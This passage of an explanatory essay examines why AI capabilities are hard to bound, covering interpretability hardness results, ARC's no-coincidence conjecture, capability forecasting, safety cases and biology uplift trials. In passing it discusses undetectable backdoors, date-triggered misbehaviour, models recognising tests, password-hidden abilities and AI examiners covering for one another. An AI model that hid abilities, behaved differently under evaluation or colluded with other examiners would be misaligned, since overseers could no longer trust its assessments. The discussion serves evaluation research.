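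| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input | Fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer alone | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete | None |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard | None |
| Find a few neurons whose activity, copied from one run into others, carries its answer with it | NP-complete | NP-hard | None |
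| Find a few neurons that overlap with every circuit able to give the answer alone | NP-hard | NP-hard | None |
| Check that removing any few of a chosen set of neurons leaves the answer unchanged | coNP-complete, but manageable for a small set | coNP-hard | Unknown |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | Fast | Unknown | Not needed |
| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not another | Fast | Unknown | Not needed |

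Under standard assumptions, "none" means that no fast method is guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. It also means that no fast randomised method finds the answer with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues also tried to confine the explosive growth in computing time to features that might stay small in practice, such as the number of layers, but proved that this fails for most of the hard tasks.

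The second-last task is fast because a program needs to test only a few of the possible removals. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the network, since the full network gives the right answer and an empty one gives none. The neurons left just before that removal form a working circuit that fails without the next neuron in the order. By repeatedly halving the range in which the break must lie, a program can find such a removal among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs. But the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

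Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular circuit-finding software is solving this easier task. One well-known program goes through the components one by one, removing each if doing so hardly changes the output. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably. This would help explain why such programs return oversized or inconsistent circuits, and why circuits that match the network on test data often fail to match it on other data.

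### When someone already knows the structure

Showing that something does *not* matter to a system raises the same difficulty. A proof that a model's answers never depend on the date would rule out Hilton's model that misbehaves in 2032. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when an auditor can show that a system would make the same decisions without one of its inputs. If the auditor has only a compact program that computes the decisions, checking this for a single input is coNP-complete, even when there are just two possible actions.

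One of Simas's examples is a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks, with four possible values per block. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every decision. Reproducing every decision on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images required 15 blocks. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of images that showed why it was necessary. One pair differed only in the top-left block but received different predictions.

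Because the classifier was a decision tree, the audit could check all 4.3 billion images by comparing the tree's endpoints, without running each image. Each endpoint covers a range of values for every block and gives one prediction. If two endpoints give different predictions but their ranges overlap on every block an auditor wants to keep, those blocks aren't always enough to determine the prediction.

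So the full check can take little work if the auditor knows the right structure. An auditor can read that structure directly from a decision tree, but not from a neural network. Simas counts discovering and validating the structure as extra work, and for a language model this would be nearly all of the work.

### Computational irreducibility

Another argument concerns how much computation it takes to predict even one run. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut, even when their rules are simple, so the quickest way to learn what they will do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility. Some critics of interpretability conclude that predicting a very advanced system's behaviour from its weights would take at least as much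 computation as running it.

Part of this has been proved. According to the time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, a program can solve some problems in *n*^3 steps that no program can solve in *n*^2. Some computations therefore have no general shortcut, and undecidability is an even stronger limit on systems that can run forever. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is normal for any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it for a trained language model. Wolfram writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that people still don't know at a fundamental level why neural networks work, which makes it hard to be confident either way.

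At present, large models are irreducible in practice. *Returning to ARC* points out that nobody can work out from the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve mathematics problems drawn from a simple distribution. The only way to find out is to run it. But Gross and colleagues' compact proofs showed that some smaller networks do have shortcuts.

Irreducibility would also matter more for some questions than for others. Answering one prompt takes little computation, so a shortcut would save little. But if no shortcut could have predicted the success of a long and expensive project such as the attack on HAWK, an evaluator would have had to run the whole project to find out. Averages may also be predictable when individual runs are not, just as the temperature of a gas is predictable without tracking each molecule. That helps with estimating failure rates, but a ceiling has to hold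 for the exceptional prompt as well as the average one.

### Why trained networks might be easier

The main reply to these hardness results is that they describe the worst case. NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every network, but the networks that defeat a method may be unusual, such as one built to imitate a difficult formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet software solves many practical cases reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit questions into satisfiability problems to use that software.

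Trained networks are a special class because they can have unusually short descriptions. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to determine all its weights, whereas most possible settings of the weights have no description that short. But getting answers from this description means repeating the training, so a useful explanation would have to be quicker to use, even if it were longer.

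Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely the inconsistent results of existing circuit-finding programs. These results are a good reason to distrust the programs, but they are weaker evidence about the networks, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

An evaluator also cannot count on helpful structure if someone has tried to hide it. Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some networks can carry hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the weights detects. The assumptions remain unproved, but as of December 2026 no published result has refuted them. According to the Alignment Research Center post, most cryptographers believe that a more general kind of disguise is possible, which would hide everything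 about an algorithm except its inputs and outputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes recording each piece of structure in a model as it forms during training. It hopes that a program running alongside the training could build an explanation in about the same time, which ARC considers little extra work for avoiding a catastrophe. This might work for a developer, but an outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights would not have the record.

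### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has also tried to state precisely why explanations should exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up 10% of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11%, they would look for an explanation, which need not be a full proof.

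The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to reversible circuits made of logic gates, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes in and puts out 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns the final zeros into ones.

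The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that reads a circuit together with a hint, and that:

- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short hint makes the program accept it;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint points to whatever structure could explain the coincidence. It doesn't have to be a proof, and the program may wrongly accept a few circuits. This allowance is essential because if the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. With 99%, the program can, for example, treat any circuit with an unusual mix of gates as suspicious without determining whether it has the property.

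The property resembles the absence of a capability, since it holds when no input of one kind produces an output of another kind. Testing can't establish either one. When *n* is 100, it would take about 10^30 tests, on average, to get one output ending in 100 zeros from an ordinary random circuit. ARC rejected an earlier version of the conjecture partly because a program could have met its requirements by running a few random inputs, without any explanation.

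Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step from logic gates towards neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. A coincidence is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they asked when networks with random weights produce such outputs. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, outputs become independent as layers are added exactly when the function each unit applies isn't a simple multiple of its input and averages zero on normally distributed (bell-curve) inputs.

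The common function max(0, *x*) fails this test because it is never negative. Two unrelated inputs reach a correlation of about 0.32 after passing through it once and 0.49 after passing through it twice, and the correlation keeps climbing towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from the function fixes the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a new setting for the conjecture. In their version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. These networks are untrained, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show that trained networks have explanations.

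### What would count for or against it

No one had published a proof or refutation of the conjecture by late 2026. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers reported that small circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it. This is mild support for the conjecture, because small circuits may not have room for less obvious structure. They also said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

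One commenter, drawing on Wolfram, objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that only *outrageous* coincidences need a reason. Ten bits can label about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. But the property in the conjecture is so unlikely that luck should never produce it, no matter how many circuits someone examines.

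The conjecture may be hard to settle. ARC suspects that, if true, it is impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics, though someone might still find a checking program that appears to work. Another commenter noticed that a refutation would have to show that unexplained circuits exist without exhibiting them, because a proof that a whole family of circuits had the property could itself serve as the hint. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) offers another route to a refutation. It shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, in which case refuting a stronger version would refute the original.

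Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they say, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models probably contain some. ARC says it might change its research direction if the conjecture is refuted.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a hint exists. A hint could reveal exactly how someone disguised a network, for example, so an explanation would exist, but nobody without the hint could find it in a reasonable time. *Returning to ARC* calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

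Rare capabilities may be the hardest to explain. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem that an explanation built to account for a model's good performance need not cover behaviour that doesn't affect performance, such as secret plotting. The explanation would have to include such behaviour while leaving out countless irrelevant details. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied that ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, but acknowledged that critics may not find them more comforting.

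Results on trained networks would be the most useful evidence. They would support ARC's case if its methods predicted rare behaviour better than sampling does and remained practical as networks grew. So far the methods have done this only for networks with random weights. According to the Alignment Research Center post, as of 2026 its researchers did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding and describing structure. The post calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

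## Systems more able than their examiners

The hardness theorems apply to weak and strong networks alike. An advanced system poses a separate problem, because it may be better than its examiners at what they want to test.

### Predicting a better chess player

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the idea, saying nobody could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves.

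A companion article, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, adds that the principle applies to prediction without a machine's help. A reader objects there that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, which is true but would take far too long. An evaluator who has a model's weights can likewise get any single answer by running the model. The principle leaves open what people can find out this way.

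Deep Blue's programmers could still predict that it would usually win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

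A match can show whether Deep Blue can beat a champion, but the limits of its ability are harder to establish. To show that Deep Blue can't win from some position, an examiner has to rule out every line of play, including lines that only a better player would notice. Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Chess positions with seven or fewer pieces now meet this condition, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play in them. If that result is a draw, no player, however intelligent, can force a win from the position.

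In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares applied Vinge's argument to AI systems that design their own successors. A system can't foresee each action of a more intelligent successor, so it has to approve the design by reasoning in general terms, such as "whatever the successor does, it will first have proved that the action is safe". They studied this using formal proofs, but acknowledged that real AI systems may not work that way.

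### Yampolskiy's stronger claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that people can't precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's actions, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

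This argument holds for an unaided person who predicts *every* decision. Someone who predicts the decisions by running a copy of the system is using the system's intelligence, so there is no contradiction. A less intelligent person can also predict some decisions. For example, a beginner can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen.

The conclusion is also about actions rather than capabilities. Anyone who reads both languages can check whether a chatbot translates a letter well, even though nobody can predict the exact words it will use.

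*On Monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) argues that monitoring can never reliably predict some capabilities before they appear. This seems right for today's methods, but proving it impossible would require an argument that also covers methods nobody has invented yet, and past surprises don't provide one. Even if the claim is true, an evaluator may still be able to find a capability once training has produced it.

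### What anyone could have known about the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, knowing what a system can do is more closely tied to being able to do it. Anyone who knows for certain that a system can write a correct proof of a statement also knows that the statement is provable.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a recent example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. If someone had analysed Claude's weights a month earlier and proved, in the manner of Gross and colleagues, that Claude would write a valid proof of the hypothesis, that analysis would itself have proved the hypothesis.

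Examiners can know in general what a system can do without knowing every specific case. For example, given enough time, a program that tries every possible proof of up to 1,000 symbols will find one for any statement that has a proof that short. We know this in advance without knowing which statements those are.

In October there was also good evidence that AI would solve more famous math problems, but it didn't show that the Riemann hypothesis would be one of them. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) recounts Anthropic's August announcement that an unreleased Claude model had made progress on a related question. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and the model had increased the share of them known to lie there. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, OpenAI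 posted solutions to hundreds of unsolved problems in October, along with progress towards the Riemann hypothesis.

Forecasts based on past progress put the solution far too late. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to remain unsolved before 2035. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that humans and AI might be able to solve it by 2050. Freedom Bunker describes a timeline of the project, compiled by Claude, that runs from 6 October to 16 November, so the work may already have been under way when Tao spoke. Examining the model's weights would not have helped forecasters either, since nobody can yet determine even a model's success rate on routine problems from its weights.

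It is still unclear how much credit Claude deserves for the achievement. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a series of transformations, and credits Claude with working out how long the series had to be. Alpöge has not published his prompts or his computing budget. Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis with his guidance, but nobody outside the project knows whether it could have done so with a prompt from a non-expert.

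### Forecasting the general level

Forecasters have predicted a model's general level better than its specific abilities. METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is one broad scale of difficulty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, which is a doubling about every 5.3 months. Extending that trend by six months gives a forecast of 6.6 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, with a wide range of 5 to 66 hours. The forecast was about half the estimate but within the range.

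Developers can also forecast from a measurement made during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measurement is called loss, or log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word-piece that actually came next in text it wasn't trained on. A lower log-perplexity is better. A value of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

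OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches levels of loss on OpenAI's own code with the abilities that appeared at each:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Converse fluently |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
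| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | Unknown |

OpenAI filled in the right-hand column only after seeing the models. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further transformative abilities at the next level, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Loss can therefore help predict that the next model will be stronger, but not what it will be able to do.

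### Breaks in the trend

Even the loss is hard to forecast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

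The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI, gw says, had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that applied two years of research at once. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. If so, someone inside the company might have seen the break coming, but an outsider who extended the line would not have.

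Loss also misses whatever a model learns later, from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
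| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. An evaluator who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

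Measures of finished models avoid this problem, but their trends have broken too. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, and these limits may have hidden the change. nostalgebraist, in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that the rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI, but not until late 2025 for Anthropic.

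METR's staff did not expect the second of these changes, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Some forecasts of AI capabilities have been too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extending METR's trend greatly overstates how well AI does real research work. Naam cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. Similarly, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed SWE-bench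 Verified.

An evaluator can use these trends to decide which tests to prepare. However, the trends don't establish an upper limit on a system's capabilities, because such a limit would have to hold even if the trends changed.

### Capabilities nobody has a concept for

An examiner in 1900 could not have asked whether a system was able to find security flaws in software, because software did not exist. Today's examiners may likewise be unable to ask about some of the capabilities of advanced AI. They can avoid some of this problem by testing whether a system can achieve an outcome, without specifying the method. For example, a test of whether a system can open a safe covers every method, including those no locksmith has thought of.

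This fails when the outcome is also new. Nobody can write a test for a kind of harm nobody has thought of, and if a model is given a broad instruction to do something surprising, there is no clear way to score the result. People may also fail to recognise an ability when they see it. If a model wrote a correct argument in a field of mathematics that didn't exist yet, a human marker might well take it for nonsense.

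### AI systems as examiners

One proposal is to have AI systems devise the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune had one model act as a scientist and propose new tasks for a second model, which could be a copy of the first. The system generated thousands of tasks and grouped them into dozens of broad areas of ability and failure. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic scoring.

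This is progress on the listing question, since nobody had to supply the tasks. But the list contains only tasks the first model generated, so it may be incomplete. The human checks also work only for tasks that people can judge.

AI examiners can also find faults in existing tests. METR's *Notes* describe a project in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Evaluators can use these findings to make their tests more realistic.

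### Whether to trust the examiner

A mathematical proof can be checked without trusting whoever found it. Alpöge acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann hypothesis proof that Claude worked out. But he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and two independent groups announced full confidence in it the next day. Lean can't check whether the final theorem correctly states the hypothesis, so people had to check that themselves, which is far less work than following the proof.

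When an AI examiner reports a capability, people can check the report themselves. If it reports a prompt that makes a model break into a computer, they can try the prompt on a test machine. If the prompt works, the model has the capability, even if the examiner is dishonest or less able than the model.

If an AI examiner reports that a model *lacks* a capability, people have to trust the examiner's skill and honesty unless it also supplies a proof they can check. To know that it would have found the capability if it were there, they have to determine what the examiner itself can do, which is the same problem they had with the model.

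Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding known abilities in models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords, and counting how many the examiner finds. This measures the examiner's skill at finding the kinds of ability that people know how to hide, but not those that people have never thought of.

Using several examiners helps if they make different mistakes. If three examiners each independently miss 20% of dangerous abilities, all three will miss the same ability about 0.8% of the time. If they are models trained on much the same text, with the same blind spots, that figure could be nearly 20%. Examiners could also cover for one another on purpose. A weaker model that people have studied for longer may be easier to trust, but it is more likely to overlook what a stronger model can do.

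## What incomplete knowledge implies for release and regulation

Companies and governments have to decide about releasing a model before anyone knows everything it can do. CFG draws a conclusion about policy from this, in three steps:

1. Tests miss some of a model's capabilities.
2. Rules that rest on testing for particular capabilities are therefore not enough to protect the public. CFG's example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and matches its safeguards to the results.
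3. Governments should therefore add measures that don't depend only on such tests. CFG suggests making developers liable for harm, controlling AI hardware, and setting up secure research facilities under international supervision.

The first step is well supported. Anthropic's April tests of Mythos Preview did not reveal that the model could break HAWK, and Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the company considers catching every failure before a release an unsolved problem.

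Whether the second step follows depends on what a rule is for. If the aim is to certify that a model is harmless in every use, one missed capability can make the certification wrong. CFG quotes the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which said it would not designate any system as "safe". But if a rule only determines whether a model needs a filter for questions about weapons, it doesn't matter that the tests missed the model's ability to use Farsi. The rule fails if the tests miss the capability it covers, or if the danger is one that no rule covers.

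The third step holds only if the added measures work in cases where the tests fail. A filter that blocks questions about known pathogens would miss the kind of threat Barnett and Thiergart describe, one that no human has considered, just as the tests would. Liability is different because a court can award damages for a harm that nobody foresaw in detail. Each added measure has drawbacks, and CFG's argument provides no way to weigh them.

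CFG makes its recommendation "for the time being", so the recommendation rests only on the fact that nobody can currently determine the full set of a system's capabilities. A future theory that made this possible would change how long the extra measures are needed, but it wouldn't help with this year's releases.

### Medicines, chemicals and drivers

The main objection is that governments already regulate many things without knowing everything they can do. Drug regulators approve a medicine for a particular condition after trials on a limited number of people, and nobody knows all its effects. Rules on a toxic chemical may need only a safe limit on exposure. A driving test assesses only driving. A decision to release a model might likewise need only upper limits on a few dangerous capabilities.

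This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete list, but approval on partial knowledge works partly because people can later find and undo mistakes. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after about five years on the market, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

AI models differ from medicines in two ways that matter here. Users can make a model more capable after its release, as Naptime's scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo without changing its weights. And nobody can recall published weights, which, unlike pills, aren't used up and can be copied indefinitely.

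The comparison with medicines holds fairly well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can watch how people use it, add filters or switch it off. Once a model's weights are published, a ceiling on its capabilities has to allow for every modification anyone makes for as long as copies exist.

### How an inability argument works

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, that relies on a ceiling. It claims that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the standard version into six premises:

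1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm.
2. The team has designed "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out those plans could also do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them.
4. Such training reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The system will still fail the tasks if it learns, or if people modify it, during the period of release.
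6. The red team is good enough at thinking of harmful plans to compete with users and with the system.

Suppose the concern is an attack on a power grid, and every plan the red team can think of requires breaking into a well-defended network. If the model can't break into even a poorly defended one, it can't carry out any of those plans. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for this kind of argument about cyberattacks.

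Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments support the premise about training, if evaluators have good demonstrations. The premise about the red team is much harder to defend, because a few dozen people have to think of whatever millions of users might try. If the system is better at planning than they are, they can't know what they have missed.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions in a footnote that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system rather than on evidence from tests. Better interpretability would help most here, though so far researchers understand only very small networks well enough to make such an argument.

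Refusing to do something is also different from being unable to do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts two claims under one heading: that a system can't cause serious harm however people modify it, and that its training makes it refuse harmful requests in tested scenarios. The second claim is about propensity, and it gives little reassurance about published weights because further training can remove the refusals.

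### Safety margins

A careful evaluator also leaves a safety margin by requiring a model to fall well short of the dangerous level, because better elicitation after the test may reveal capabilities that the test missed.

The Naptime result shows how large the safety margin may have to be. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can exploit half of a set of security flaws, and the evaluator uses a fivefold margin, so a model must score below 10% to pass. GPT-4 Turbo would have passed with its first score of 5%. New scaffolding then raised its score to 71%, about 14 times as high. To allow for an increase that large, the evaluator would have had to set the limit at about 3.5%. Past improvements are some guide to the right margin, but it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

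A margin also shrinks with each new model. METR's time horizons rose from about 3 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would have used up a fourfold margin in six months. Progress may also be less steady than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limit of its assessment of misaligned AI, the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and that later ones would rely on other arguments. Once a model has such a capability, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent people or the model from using it. Evidence of an upper limit on the model's capabilities is then no longer enough. The developer also needs evidence about the filters, the security of the weights and the people with access.

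### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can sometimes measure an upper limit on the outcome itself instead of relying on indirect proxy tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

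The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a common laboratory virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference could have been due to chance.

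Because so few people finished, the researchers also used a statistical model to combine the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, AI probably made success no more than 2.6 times as likely. The completion rate gives a simpler upper limit. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for similar people with the same help is probably below 13%.

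These upper limits are weaker than they look. Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing all three tasks. The researchers also chose the statistical model after the trial. That model estimates an average effect, so an unusually skilled user might gain much more.

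The trial also covers a particular kind of user. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, so the trial didn't measure whether anyone could complete a whole project alone.

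The last model the participants received was Claude Opus 4.1, on 18 August 2025. The results appeared in February 2026, the same month as Opus 4.6. A ceiling of this kind is already out of date for the newest models when it is published. Even for the models tested, it could rise as people get better at using them or build tools around them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

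Controlled trials of how much a model helps people towards a biological weapon are slow and expensive. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon, so the trial measured planning rather than laboratory work.

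### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

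Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether its models have crossed CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and the company considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic therefore treats the model as having the capability, and protects it with filters, limits on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. It treats Opus 5.5 the same way. This is sensible when nobody can settle the question, because mistakenly blocking some useful research is much better than helping someone make a weapon.

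Anthropic still relies on an inability argument for CB-2. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert had yet given any model a 4. Anthropic also cites the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

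Some of the evidence for Mythos 5.1 points the other way. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, five biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI. On every measure, one biologist without a background in plant disease outscored one who had it.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the CB-2 decision depends mostly on failures people saw while working with the model. These failures are reasonable evidence about today's users, but better training methods or better ways of combining models could remove them.

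Even a well-chosen threshold can be hard to apply. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold once referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic describes the newer wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, as a clarification. But the new wording appears harder to meet. The next major model, Mythos 5, fell between the two. Anthropic judged that it didn't cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

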